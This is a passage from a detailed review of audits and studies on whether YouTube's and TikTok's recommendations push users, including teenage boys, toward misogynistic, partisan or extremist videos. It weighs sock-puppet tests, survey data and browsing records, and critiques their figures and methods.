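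The researchers scrolled through eight rounds of 50 recommended videos on each phone. After each of the first seven rounds, they searched for a new term, then watched and liked the top five results. The ordinary accounts searched for football, gaming, gym tips, "hot girls", men's mental health, comedy and the game Call of Duty. The curious accounts searched for Andrew Tate, Jordan Peterson, "Red Pill" (a manosphere term for waking up to men's supposed oppression) and similar terms. The researchers scrolled past most recommended videos after a few seconds, but watched and liked any that were anti-feminist, racist, anti-LGBTQ or from the manosphere.

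They labelled 61.5% of the recommendations on Shorts and 34.7% of those on TikTok as "toxic". The label covers much more than misogyny, including conspiracy theories, right-wing commentary and "alpha masculinity", meaning videos that promote dominance, physical strength and emotional control as the way to be a man. Explicit attacks on women or feminism, together with sexist stereotypes, made up 23.9% of the recommendations on Shorts and 8.3% on TikTok. These averages hide large differences between accounts:

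| Account | First manosphere video, Shorts | Misogynistic or anti-feminist, Shorts | First manosphere video, TikTok | Misogynistic or anti-feminist, TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 16 | 17 min 27 s | 10.5% | 8 min 49 s | 16% |
| Ordinary, 18 | 2 min 1 s | 12% | 14 min 45 s | 2% |
| Curious, 16 | 8 min 10 s | 41% | 10 min 6 s | 4% |
| Curious, 18 | 1 min 54 s | 32% | 25 min 4 s | 12% |

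For the accounts with ordinary interests, the average was about 11% on Shorts and 9% on TikTok, which is hardly a difference with only two accounts on each. For the accounts that searched for the manosphere, the average was 36.5% on Shorts and 8% on TikTok. YouTube seems to have responded much more strongly to the searches and likes than TikTok did.

The times in the table are for the first manosphere video of any kind, including alpha masculinity. On Shorts, the ordinary 18-year-old account got its first explicitly misogynistic video in the third round, after at least 100 recommendations, and the ordinary 16-year-old account got its first in the fifth, after at least 200. The times are also a poor guide to what a boy would experience, because the researchers swiped so fast that the 16-year-old account went through more than 150 videos in its 17 minutes.

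That account's recommendations also depended heavily on what the researchers did. In the first three rounds, it received nothing they considered toxic. In the fourth, it received four alpha masculinity videos, which they liked. They then searched for "hot girls" and liked the top five results, and in the next round 76% of its recommendations were toxic. Either the likes or the search could have caused the jump.

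The first round, before any searches, comes closest to measuring unprompted recommendations. In that round, 13 of the 200 videos shown to the four Shorts accounts were toxic, and only one of the 13 was explicitly misogynistic. All 13 went to the two accounts set up as 18-year-olds, three to one and ten to the other. The researchers had set up those two accounts in the same way, so the gap suggests how much results can vary by chance or because of a few early likes. The two accounts set up as 16-year-olds received none, which could mean that YouTube was more careful with minors, but two accounts are too few to tell.

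According to the report's summary, 78% of the recommendations on Shorts and 76% of those on TikTok were toxic by the last round, but the report's table gives averages of 74.5% and 72%. The higher figures match those for one account on each app, the curious 18-year-old, so the researchers may have copied them from the wrong column. By either set of figures, roughly three-quarters of the recommendations were toxic.

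Andrew Tate appeared 582 times in the recommended Shorts and just over 90 times on TikTok. His own accounts were inactive when the researchers collected the data, but other people had reposted clips of him. An audit that labels channels, as the far-right audits did, would miss most of these clips because they can come from little-known accounts.

### The tests of 2026

The tests that made news in 2026 provide much less evidence about YouTube. For the *Sydney Morning Herald*, the journalist Amber Schultz set up one phone as a 17-year-old boy called Jaden Michael. According to Vreme, a Serbian news magazine, the boy's TikTok feed was presenting men and women as opposing sides after 13 minutes. After 18 minutes it showed a claim that feminism was destroying the world, and five minutes later it showed videos that Schultz described as violent and misogynistic. Until then she had only scrolled.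 Over the next hour, the feed showed women in a traditional role, looking pretty and accepting a man as their boss. Most of that hour is weaker evidence, because Schultz began to like videos and follow accounts 30 minutes into the test.

Chanel Contos, founder of the Australian campaign group Teach Us Consent, gave a similar figure in a speech reported by the education news site EducationHQ. She claimed that boys aged 16 to 18 are likely to see misogynistic content less than 25 minutes after they sign up to social media, even if they have set their preferences to exclude it. Her claim was about social media in general, so it can't be used as an estimate for YouTube.

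Marc Fennell, a presenter for the Australian broadcaster ABC, waited much longer. Delaney and Rose (2026), in *Marc Fennell set up a burner phone*, describe how he posed as a man born in 2001 and only scrolled, without liking, saving or clicking on anything. He took the phone to a boys' school, a gym and a construction site, hoping it would pick up something from nearby phones. He first saw fitness tips, then cryptocurrency schemes within days, advice to "dominate your woman" by the third week, and racist AI-generated videos by the fifth.

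Schultz didn't like any videos in her first half hour either, so avoiding likes doesn't explain why the other test took weeks rather than minutes. The two testers may have used different apps, scrolled for different amounts of time each day and lingered on different videos. Lingering matters because an app can treat the time spent on a video as a sign of interest, even if the tester only scrolls.

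### What can a handful of accounts show?

A small test is enough to show that YouTube can recommend misogynistic videos to a new account posing as a 16-year-old, because a single such recommendation proves it. The Australian and Irish tests both showed this.

The fact that every account in a test received such a video is weak evidence that YouTube targets boys. Suppose 1% of all Shorts were misogynistic and YouTube recommended Shorts at random, regardless of age, sex or behaviour. An account that scrolled through 400 Shorts would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one misogynistic video, and there would be a 93% chance that all four accounts in a test saw one. To show that YouTube directs these videos at boys, the researchers would have needed accounts posing as girls or older men for comparison.

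The rise from 0% to 76% in the Dublin test can hardly be due to chance. But the researchers had liked every toxic video and swiped past nearly everything else. An account that did the same for chess might also have ended up with little but chess. The test lacked a comparison group of accounts that liked something harmless just as consistently. If their feeds filled up with it more slowly, that would be evidence that YouTube favours the manosphere. If they filled up at the same rate, YouTube could still be seriously criticised, but for treating misogyny like any other interest.

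The blank accounts could have provided part of the comparison by showing how much toxic content YouTube recommends to someone who only scrolls, but the report's results tables don't include these accounts.

A test on TikTok came closer to ordinary behaviour. For *Normalizing toxicity*, Regehr, Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025) ran four accounts for an hour a day over seven days in 2023, without likes or searches. Each account represented an invented viewer whose interests were based on interviews with ten young people who had seen or engaged with online misogyny. But a researcher watched videos in full when they suited the invented viewer, and some of these viewers were already interested in men's rights or male victimhood. According to Baker and colleagues, an earlier report by Regehr's team found four times as much misogynistic content after five days. That is plausible for TikTok, but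 it isn't an estimate for YouTube.

### What boys report

Baker and colleagues quote a boy of 16 or 17 who took part in research by Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation. He said liking a single video could change everything he was recommended, until "it's all you get after a while if you're not careful". His account fits what happened on the Dublin phones, but he didn't say which app he meant, and he could have paid more attention to the videos that bothered him.

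Surveys show how many boys have come across the best-known figures, but not how they found them. The pollster YouGov surveyed Australians aged 16 and 17 in connection with the Reset Australia study, and Thomas reports that 25% of the young men had seen Jordan Peterson's content, compared with 6% of the young women. YouTube had recommended his content to all ten test accounts. Thomas suggests that the accounts' right-wing histories may explain the difference between the test and survey results, which is a good reason not to treat the accounts as typical boys.

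Two American surveys from late 2026 seem to disagree about Andrew Tate's popularity with boys. *One in three teen boys follows Andrew Tate at least a little* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a third of teenage boys said they followed him to some extent, and that these boys held more rigid views of manhood. *MrBeast, Not The ‘Manosphere’* (Sabgir, 2026) reports a poll of about 1,200 boys aged 12 to 17 on their favourite person or account online. Of the 569 who named one, about 36% chose MrBeast, who is known for stunts and giveaways, and almost none chose a manosphere figure.

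Both surveys can be right, because a boy who sometimes watches Tate may not name him when asked an open question about his favourite. Neither survey can show whether recommendations led boys to Tate, since they may also have heard of him from friends or searched for him. The link with rigid views could run in either direction too, because boys who already hold them may be more likely to follow Tate.

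### Do anti-feminist videos lead to the far right?

Critics also worry that the manosphere is a gateway to white nationalism. One of the two unseeded accounts in the Australian test followed such a path, but the other didn't. According to Thomas, the first went from clips of Peterson and Shapiro to "sigma male" videos, which celebrate the self-reliant loner, and then to music videos about Nazi soldiers and Hitler.

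On the Dublin phones, Shorts recommended more right-wing commentary to the accounts that had searched for manosphere content. It made up 18% and 28% of their last rounds, compared with 2% and none for the accounts with ordinary interests. Baker and colleagues describe this category as mostly American punditry against transgender people and "woke" politics, so it is very different from Alt-right content. The researchers also liked many of these videos as they appeared.

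The largest study of the question, *Are Anti-Feminist Communities Gateways to the Far Right?* (Mamié, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2021), tracked people rather than recommendations. It analysed more than 300 million comments posted from 2006 to 2018 on 526 YouTube channels and 115 Reddit forums. It measured how far commenters in manosphere communities overlapped with those in Alt-right ones, then checked whether manosphere commenters went on to comment on Alt-right content more often than people from comparison groups, such as the audiences of media channels.

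They found a large overlap, and manosphere commenters were more likely than the comparison groups to move on to the Alt-right. Both effects varied widely in size between YouTube and Reddit and between parts of the manosphere. The comparison groups make this much stronger evidence of a gateway than one account's path to Hitler videos, but it doesn't show that YouTube's recommendations led anybody to the Alt-right. People who resent feminism may be drawn to the far right anyway, and a comment doesn't record whether its author arrived through a recommendation, a search or a link from a friend.

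## What does YouTube recommend to an account with a partisan watch history?

YouTube fills the homepage of a partisan account mostly with videos from the same side of politics. The account's watch history has much less effect on what plays next, and the main audits found little sign that the recommendations become steadily more extreme. Some accounts do get recommendations from channels that researchers class as problematic.

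### Training and testing 100,000 sock puppets

Most of this evidence comes from sock puppets that researchers train by playing them videos. Haroon and colleagues, whose slant score was described earlier, put each of their 100,000 puppets through the same routine:

1. Start a fresh browser, isolated from all the others.
2. Assign it to one of five groups (very left, left, centre, right or very right) and play it 100 random videos with that slant, for 30 seconds each.
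3. Record the recommendations on its homepage.
4. Open a seed video and follow the up-next recommendation again and again, for up to 20 steps.

The last step imitates a viewer who leaves autoplay running. None of the training videos came from the channels the team classed as problematic.

The puppets had no Google accounts, because Google requires a phone number to verify each new account and getting 100,000 numbers was impractical. Haroon and colleagues explain that YouTube can still personalise recommendations through cookies. But each puppet's history consisted of 50 minutes of viewing, with no likes, subscriptions or searches.

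### The homepage

YouTube's homepage typically showed eight videos before the viewer scrolled down. Haroon and colleagues report how often these matched the puppet's politics:

| Recommendation | Very-left puppets | Very-right puppets |
|---|---|---|
| First video, same group as the puppet | 58% | 65.5% |
| First video, same side | 77% | 81.7% |
| First video, opposite side | 16.2% | 8.3% |
| First eight, same group as the puppet | 33.6% | 48% |
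| First eight, same side | 57.2% | 68.7% |
| First eight, opposite side | 23% | 14.3% |

This is good evidence of a partial filter bubble. Among the first eight videos recommended to the very-right puppets, about one in seven still leaned left. The percentages presumably leave out videos the team couldn't score because too few politically connected people had shared them on Twitter, so we don't know how much of the homepage was unrelated to politics.

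YouTube's recommendations followed the political leaning of the videos a puppet had watched more closely than the channel they came from. The team also trained just over thirty puppets on Fox News alone and a similar number on MSNBC. The first recommendation nearly always leaned the same way as the training channel. But only 21 of the 176 homepage videos recommended to the Fox News puppets came from Fox News, and only 23 of the 184 recommended to the MSNBC puppets came from MSNBC.

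### Does the up-next trail become more extreme?

As very-right puppets followed the up-next trail, the average slant of the very-right videos they watched rose from +0.77 to +0.79. For very-left puppets and very-left videos, it moved from −0.75 to −0.79. These changes are statistically significant but tiny. If the people who shared a video followed 100 well-known partisans between them, a rise from +0.77 to +0.79 would mean that one of the 100 was on the right instead of the left.

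The measure is also limited because it covers only videos in the puppet's own group. A very-right video must score at least +0.6, so the average for that group could not have started much lower than it did. A puppet trained on right-wing videos could have moved on to very-right ones without changing its group's average, because the very-right videos would not count toward it. The result therefore shows that the very-right videos did not become much more partisan, but it can't rule out movement between groups.

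Haroon and colleagues measured such movement separately by comparing the share of very-right videos at each step with the share among the seeds. For very-right puppets, the share was 1.7 times the seed share after one step and about 1.4 times after 20. If a fifth of the seeds were very right, the share would have risen from 20% to 34% and then fallen to about 27%. Most of the increase came with the first click, although the paper describes it as an increase deeper in the trail. For very-left puppets, the share of very-left videos stayed roughly level.

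An earlier version of the paper, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), reported slightly larger shifts, from +0.78 to +0.83 on the right and from −0.80 to −0.86 on the left, and called them radicalisation. The published version describes its shifts as "unlikely to be democratically impactful". Both versions give the same numbers of puppets and videos, so the difference probably comes from the analysis rather than new data.

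The earlier version also has a useful test that separates a puppet's history from the video it starts with. The researchers compared each group's recommendations with those of the centre puppets, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. To calculate it, they took every possible slant score, worked out what share of each group's recommendations fell at or below it, and found the largest gap between the two shares. In percentage points, the gaps were:

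| Puppets | Homepage | Trail from a seed with the puppet's slant | Trail from a centre seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very left | 14.4 | 12.7 | 2.5 |
| Left | 7.8 | 10.9 | 1.4 |
| Right | 10.9 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| Very right | 20.6 | 22.8 | 6.0 |

When every trail started from a centre video, most of the difference between the groups disappeared. The starting video evidently mattered much more than the watch history, which fits YouTube's statement that the current video is the main signal for what to play next. History still had some effect, mainly on the very-right puppets. The published paper cites a 2022 audit by Ledwich, Zaitsev and Laukemper that also found more personalisation on the homepage than in up-next recommendations.

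### Videos from "problematic" channels

The published audit's most worrying result concerns its list of problematic channels. Across all the puppets, their share of up-next recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then fell. Haroon and colleagues also give totals for the whole trail, from which we can calculate each group's average:

| Puppets | Recommendations collected | From problematic channels | Share |
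|---|---|---|---|
| Very left | 1,650,151 | 17,374 | 1.05% |
| Left | 1,634,174 | 15,132 | 0.93% |
| Centre | 1,598,058 | 16,101 | 1.01% |
| Right | 1,560,922 | 19,239 | 1.23% |
| Very right | 1,535,263 | 22,146 | 1.44% |

A very-right watch history led to about four more problematic videos per 1,000 recommendations than a centrist one. Haroon and colleagues think this is probably because most of the listed channels lean right.

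Problematic videos were a small share of recommendations, but 36.1% of puppets received at least one along the trail. The figure was 32% for the left and centre puppets and 40% for the very-right ones. A low rate per video can produce a high rate per trail. If each video had a constant 2.5% chance of coming from a listed channel, the chance of getting at least one such video in 20 would be 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%.

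That calculation is only an illustration, because 2.5% was the peak and the average over the whole trail was about 1.1%. At 1.1%, the chance of meeting at least one such video among 20 would be about 20%. But the totals in the table work out at about 80 recommendations per puppet, or four per step, which would raise the chance to about 60%. The observed 36% is well below that, so if it is based on the same recommendations as the table, such videos must have been concentrated among some of the puppets. Nearly two thirds of the puppets met none, and the rest met an average of about two and a half.

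The list mixes extremist channels with much milder ones, and the article reports only one total for all of them. That total peaked at 2.5% of recommendations, so the listed Alt-right, white identitarian and men's rights channels together accounted for at most that share, and possibly far less.

The list could also have missed extremist channels, especially later in the trail. Haroon and colleagues measured the share of recommended channels that appeared anywhere in the earlier studies that supplied the list, including channels those studies had classed as harmless. It fell from 37.9% at the first step to 21.6% at the twentieth. They think this explains why problematic recommendations seemed to decline after the tenth step, and that the true share of such recommendations was probably higher. They may be right, but the unlisted channels could also have been about music or sport.

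Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who led the far-right audit, praised the study's quality and scale in Tech Policy Press' *New Study Suggests Right-Wing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm*. He said the study indicated that following the rabbit hole "increases the recommendation of extreme content". This describes the first ten steps accurately only if everything on the list counts as extreme.

### Do the puppets resemble real viewers?

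No real person has a watch history like a puppet's. Even a committed partisan watches some music, sport or repair videos, and few people stop every video after 30 seconds. Such a uniform history gives YouTube an unusually clear signal, so the puppets' homepages probably matched their politics more closely than most partisans' homepages do.

Haroon and colleagues defend their training in an appendix by comparing it with the watch histories of human users. They also tested a less uniform history on just over thirty puppets, which watched a mixture of 40% very-left, 20% centre and 40% very-right videos. These puppets also received a growing share of problematic recommendations along the trail, which suggests that the increase doesn't require a one-sided history. But all the videos in the mixture were political, so the test doesn't address the objection about music and sport.

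The puppets could also understate personalisation. Caleb Cain's history contained more than 12,000 videos, and a real viewer may also have years of likes and subscriptions. YouTube could take watching only 30 seconds of a long video as a sign that the viewer didn't like it. It's therefore hard to say whether the audit's figures are too high or too low for a real partisan, especially one who has been watching for years.

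### Real accounts, fixed clicks

In *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) used real watch histories instead of invented ones, recruiting 1,639 American YouTube users in autumn 2020. The participants logged in to their own accounts and installed a browser plug-in that recorded their recommendations. Each started from a video chosen at random from a set of 24 on political and non-political subjects.

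Some participants then clicked whichever recommendation interested them most. The others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation. Since the rule removes the viewer's choice while keeping their watch history, any remaining difference between partisans should come from how YouTube personalises the list.

Republicans received somewhat more conservative recommendations than other participants when they chose what to click, but not when they followed the fixed rules. Brown and colleagues conclude that the mild echo chambers they found (their term for filter bubbles) came mainly from users' behaviour. The slant of the current video strongly predicted the slant of the next recommendations. The two most recent videos mattered most, and the influence of earlier ones faded quickly. Republicans and Democrats who clicked on a conservative video would therefore both get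 more conservative suggestions.

In the study, a "content rabbit hole" is a run of similar videos that need not become more extreme. On average, recommendations became narrower but not more extreme, and they moved towards moderately conservative videos whatever the participant's politics.

This is compatible with the strong matching on the puppets' homepages, because Brown and colleagues studied the recommendations people get while moving from video to video. The puppets' histories also made little difference there once the trails started from a centre video. Brown and colleagues' result is limited because being a Republican is different from having a partisan watch history, and plenty of Republicans must use YouTube mainly for other things. The participants were also volunteers in a single session, so the averages are weak evidence about the few people who watch far-right videos every day.

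An earlier analysis by the same team did look for unusual cases. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, the team's account of that work, describes 527 users who followed fixed rules for 20 steps. The researchers scored the slant of videos based on which of 1,230 political Reddit forums people had posted them to. They then trained a language model on those scores to estimate the slant of videos that nobody had shared on a political forum, using each video's title, tags and description.

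The team inspected each user's path and counted 14 people, or about 3%, as having ended up in a rabbit hole. Their recommendations varied little and had become more liberal or more conservative than 95% of all recommendations in the study, though not necessarily extremist. An average across all users can hide a few cases like these.

The working paper from that period, *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2022), attributed the mild echo chambers to the algorithm, but the 2026 paper attributes them mainly to users' choices. The later conclusion is more convincing because it is based on a direct comparison between people who chose their videos and people who didn't.

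### What do accounts without a partisan history get?

To judge the effect of a partisan history, we need to know what YouTube recommends without one. In the audit by Haroon and colleagues, those recommendations leaned right. The centre puppets' first homepage video was right or very right in 44.4% of cases, centrist in 30.1%, and on the left in about a quarter. Puppets that had watched a balanced mixture of left and right videos also got homepages that leaned heavily to the right.

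The rightward drift that Brown and colleagues found seems to support this, but according to PsyPost's *YouTube's recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests*, an audit using 360 bots, each with its own new Google account, found that YouTube leaned left. The direction of any general bias is therefore unsettled and could depend on the accounts, the date or the way researchers score slant. Brookings adds that even a real drift to the right could occur either because YouTube favours conservative videos or simply because there are more of them to recommend.

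In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) studied accounts with no watch history during the 2022 French presidential campaign. From 17 January to 10 April, they ran more than 12,000 sessions, each in a new browser that they deleted afterwards. A bot opened YouTube's French "National News" section, watched a random video for about five minutes, then let autoplay choose the next four. They collected about 1.31 million recommendations from the column beside the videos.

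The researchers labelled the 1,000 most frequently recommended sources, which received 89.6% of all recommendations. They gave a political label only to politicians and other figures with a clear party affiliation. Of the recommendations that went to politicians labelled far left, moderate left, centre, moderate right or far right, about 99% or more went to the far left and far right.

The size of this effect is much less certain because the paper's counts are inconsistent. It reports 444,116 recommendations for far-left politicians and 150,927 for far-right ones. But it treats politicians as part of a larger category of "YouTube-native" creators, which received between about 51,000 and 65,000 recommendations at the first and last of the five steps, or roughly 300,000 across all five. The sample sizes for the paper's statistical models, about 88,000 for the far left and 15,000 for the far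 right, would fit within that total. The far right's share of all recommendations would be about 12% based on the reported counts but about 1% based on the sample sizes.

The pattern appeared at the first step, when a bot's only history was the video it was watching. After a far-right video, the odds of another far-right recommendation were about 14 times the baseline; for the far left, they were about seven times the baseline. Yet the overall prominence of the two extremes increased only slightly over the five steps. Figeac and colleagues conclude that autoplay sustained the imbalance but did little to create it.

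These labels describe a politician's party, not the content of a particular video. The far-left group includes Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a presidential candidate, so one of his ordinary campaign speeches would count as far left. Moderates may also appear scarce partly because an interview with a centrist minister on a television channel would count as television. Figeac and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether YouTube favoured the far left and far right or merely reflected what was available on the site. To find out, they would have needed to know how many videos each party's politicians had uploaded and how popular those videos already were.

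## How do real viewers reach extremist videos?

In the United States in 2020, most views of extremist channels on YouTube came from people who already subscribed to at least one such channel, and nearly half came straight after a page outside YouTube. Few came from a recommendation to someone new to the material. This evidence comes from volunteers whose browsers recorded what they watched and what YouTube recommended. The evidence is weaker for the years in which the accusation arose. Comments show that many people moved from milder channels to the Alt-right, but not how they got there.

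### Commenters who moved to the Alt-right

The evidence of movement comes from the commenters whom Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tracked from 2017 to 2018. The appendix to their paper gives the counts for people who started out on the milder channels and for a comparison group from the media channels:

| | Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web only | Media only |
|---|---|---|
| Commenters in 2017 | 1,251,674 | 696,297 |
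| Those the team could still track in 2018 | 619,501 | 214,600 |
| Those who commented on an Alt-right video in 2018 | 74,534 | 7,809 |
| Share of those still tracked | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| Share of the original group | 6.0% | 1.1% |

The paper reports the 12%, which leaves out people who disappeared from the data, presumably because they didn't comment on any of the audit's channels in 2018. Including them halves the figure and cuts the media group's by more than two thirds. (The paper's text implies about 5% for the media group, slightly more than the appendix does.)

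The paper's main result, that roughly 40% of Alt-right commenters in 2018 had started out on the milder channels, is very approximate. The researchers tracked four groups of people, who started in 2006–2012, 2013–2015, 2016 and 2017. The appendix gives each group's share of those commenters, and the shares add up to about 126%, although nobody was supposed to be in more than one group.

People also moved in the other direction. Of those who commented only on Alt-right videos in 2017 and were still commenting a year later, 45% commented on an Alt-lite video in 2018, 30% on an Intellectual Dark Web video and 54% on a media channel. These rates are much higher than 12%, probably because the Alt-right was so small. Someone who comments widely is more likely to comment on a big group of channels than on a tiny one. People counted as having moved to the Alt-right even if they kept commenting on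 milder videos, so some of this "migration" may just be people broadening what they watched.

Still, 74,534 people is a lot, and the 12% is more than three times the rate for media channels. Comments don't show what brought these people to Alt-right channels. One possible reason is that there was more to find, since the channels published 5,843 videos in 2018, up from 958 in 2015.

The media group is a useful comparison because it faced the same growth in supply, but its members probably had different interests from the start. The media channels include *GQ*, *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan*. People who comment on Alt-lite videos are presumably more interested in politics and more hostile to feminism than a typical *Glamour* viewer, so we would expect more of them to try Alt-right videos even if YouTube recommended nothing. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their work offers "little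 insight on why these radicalization pipelines exist".

### What comments leave out

The researchers checked 900 random comments, 300 from each group of channels, and found only five that criticised the video. This is strong evidence that commenters in general rarely comment on extremist videos to argue with them. The evidence is weaker for people who had just arrived from milder channels and left a single comment, since they may have been more likely than regulars to object.

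Most viewers don't comment. The paper defends its use of comments partly by saying that Alt-right videos had nearly one comment for every five views by 2018. But its appendix lists about 2.7 million comments and 106 million views for that year, or one comment for every 39 views. The first figure may be an average of the comment-to-view ratios of individual videos, which could be higher. On either figure, commenters are a small and unusually keen part of the audience.

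A person's first comment may also come long after they started watching. Someone could have watched Alt-right videos throughout 2017 without commenting, then left a first comment in 2018, and the method would count them as a newcomer. Another person could have moved to the Alt-right and never commented there. The true rate of movement among viewers could therefore be higher or lower than 12%.

### Four years of web browsing

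Browsing records include people who watch without commenting. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) used records from 309,813 Americans on a panel run by Nielsen, an audience-measurement company. The records covered desktop browsing on and off YouTube from January 2016 to December 2019. The researchers sorted political channels by leaning, with a separate category for "anti-woke" channels, which oppose progressive ideas and politics.

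Most of the news people watched on YouTube came from mainstream and largely centrist channels. Far-right viewers watched more than average but were a small and stable share of the news audience. Anti-woke channels grew steadily.

The panel also shows which page a person had open before each video. For anti-woke and far-right videos, 36% to 41% of views followed a page outside YouTube, 36% to 39% followed another YouTube video, and 21% to 23% followed some other YouTube page, such as the homepage or search results. Recommendations can't explain the views that followed a page outside YouTube, but they could explain many of the others, through clicks in the sidebar or on the homepage. The records don't show what YouTube recommended, so researchers can't distinguish those clicks from searches and visits to a favourite channel.

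Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that far-right videos did not become more common as a session went on. An increase would be expected if recommendations led people toward more extreme videos. They also found no clear evidence that anti-woke channels were a gateway to the far right. These findings are compatible with the commenters' shift toward more extreme channels, because tens of thousands of people can make that shift while most of the audience does not.

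A study of single sessions could miss a gradual change that appears only between sessions, because YouTube's homepage draws on weeks or years of viewing. A few people's viewing could also change a lot without changing the average much.

The researchers concluded that political viewing on YouTube reflects preferences that people also show elsewhere on the web. People who watched far-right videos also tended to visit far-right websites, which fits that conclusion, but YouTube could have introduced some of them to those sites. Researchers can't tell from browsing records what the same people would have watched without the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) later addressed this problem with an experiment in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

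### Recording what YouTube recommended

The best data on real viewers come from Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. They recruited 1,181 Americans through the polling firm YouGov, including extra people who used YouTube heavily or had expressed resentment about race or gender, then weighted the results to resemble the adult population. Between 21 July and 31 December 2020, a browser extension logged the participants' web visits and saved a copy of each YouTube video page they opened, including its recommendations. The subscribe button in each copy also showed whether the viewer was subscribed to the channel.

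The channel lists come from earlier studies. The 290 "extremist" channels include the Alt-right and other white supremacist channels. The 322 "alternative" channels combine the Alt-lite, the Intellectual Dark Web, men's rights activists and critics of "social justice warriors". Joe Rogan's channel alone accounted for 26% of the time spent on alternative videos, so "alternative" doesn't mean extremist.

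Over the study, 15.4% of participants watched at least one alternative video and 6.1% watched at least one extremist video, while 43.5% watched at least one video from a mainstream media channel. Alternative videos made up 2.96% of all views, and extremist videos made up 0.51%.

Among participants who saw any extremist video, the median time spent watching them was 0.6 minutes a week. About 0.6% of participants, or about seven people in a sample this size, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, and 1.7% accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels. In the supplement to the preprint, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) report that the heaviest viewers of alternative channels spent a median of 29 hours a week on YouTube, and the heaviest viewers of extremist channels 16 hours. The median for all participants was 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes.

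### Resentment and viewing

Chen and colleagues had answers to a 2018 survey from 851 of the participants. Two questions measured hostile sexism on a scale from 1 to 5. One was whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain about discrimination. Four others measured racial resentment.

People who scored higher on hostile sexism spent far more time on alternative and extremist channels. In the statistical model, each extra point on the scale multiplied the expected time by about 5.5 for alternative channels and about 5 for extremist ones. From the lowest score to the highest, expected time rose from 0.4 to 383 minutes a week for alternative channels and from 0.08 to 51 minutes for extremist ones. The estimates at the top of the scale are very uncertain, and the one for alternative channels could be anywhere from 76 to 1,933 minutes.

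Racial resentment also predicted viewing, but not once the model took hostile sexism into account. This doesn't rule out a role for racism, because the two scores had a correlation of 0.84, which makes their effects hard to separate. The result, like the comments on manosphere channels, suggests that the audiences for misogynistic and white nationalist material overlap. Feelings towards Jews were not associated with viewing.

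The survey came before the recorded viewing, so what people watched in 2020 can't have caused their answers. But they may have been watching similar videos long before 2018.

### Subscriptions and outside links

People who subscribed to the channel they were watching accounted for 60.8% of the views of alternative videos and 54.7% of the views of extremist ones. Including anyone who subscribed to at least one channel of the same type raises these figures to 92.9% and 84.7%. People who watched at least one extremist video but subscribed to no extremist channel spent an average of 0.04 minutes (two to three seconds) a week on such videos.

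Chen and colleagues also recorded the page that each person had viewed just before the video:

| Previous page | Alternative videos | Extremist videos | Mainstream media videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside YouTube | 52.4% | 46.6% | 41.7% |
| Video from the same type of channel | 19.6% | 21.3% | 25.6% |

Outside pages were a major source of views for extremist videos, but they were also important for mainstream videos. The two groups differed more in the kinds of page that preceded a view. Alternative social media sites such as Gab, Parler and 4chan preceded 9.3% of views of extremist videos, a large share for such small sites.

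The extension couldn't detect which link a person had clicked, so the researchers treated the page viewed just before a video as the source of the visit. Someone who read a news article and then opened a video from a bookmark would count as having arrived from the news site. This probably overstates the role of outside links somewhat.

Researchers at Northeastern University found in 2024 that much of the viewing of extremist YouTube videos happens on other websites that embed them. Anyone who counts only visits to YouTube's own pages will miss these views. The owner of the other website chose to show the video, so YouTube's recommender isn't responsible for that first view.

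### How many people followed a rabbit hole?

Chen and colleagues turned the rabbit-hole story into four conditions and applied them one after another:

| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It took them to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
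| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1% of participants met all four conditions and ended up at an extremist video. Long sessions didn't contain a higher share of alternative or extremist videos than short ones, which is consistent with results from the Nielsen panel.

The third condition removes about 70% of the visits that met the first two. When someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel, they usually subscribed to that channel already. Earlier studies of recommendations couldn't have shown this because they had no record of subscriptions.

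A single click is enough to meet the test, whereas a rabbit hole usually means a run of recommendations that become more extreme. But the test can't detect a change within a category. A move from Joe Rogan to a men's rights activist wouldn't count because both are in the "alternative" category, although critics of YouTube have exactly that kind of path in mind.

A small percentage can also be many people. If 1% of the roughly 258 million adults in the United States had followed a recommendation to an extremist video in this way, that would be about 2.6 million people in less than half a year, with a margin of error from under one million to more than 4.5 million. Most of them presumably watched very little, since nonsubscribers spent little time on these channels.

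Of the recommendations YouTube showed beside extremist videos, 41.1% led to other extremist videos and about 13% to alternative ones. Together, these two types made up 54.3% of the recommendations there, but 73.8% of those that viewers clicked. This is good evidence of a filter bubble that viewers' own choices made narrower.

People who subscribed to no extremist channel received 55% of all recommendations to extremist videos and made 51% of the clicks on them. The emphasis on subscribers tends to obscure this nearly even split. The paper is still correct that nonsubscribers "rarely see or follow" such recommendations, because nonsubscribers are the great majority of users and the total number of these recommendations and clicks was tiny. Some people counted as nonsubscribers may have been subscribers, since the extension could check a subscription only when the person opened one of the channel's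 videos.

### The same project, two headlines

The team had published a first analysis two and a half years earlier, with quite different emphasis. In *Exposure to Alternative & Extremist Content on YouTube*, a report for the Anti-Defamation League, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues called exposure to these channels "disturbingly common". The figures compare as follows:

| | Report, 2021 | Journal article, 2023 |
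|---|---|---|
| Participants with the extension | 915 | 1,181 |
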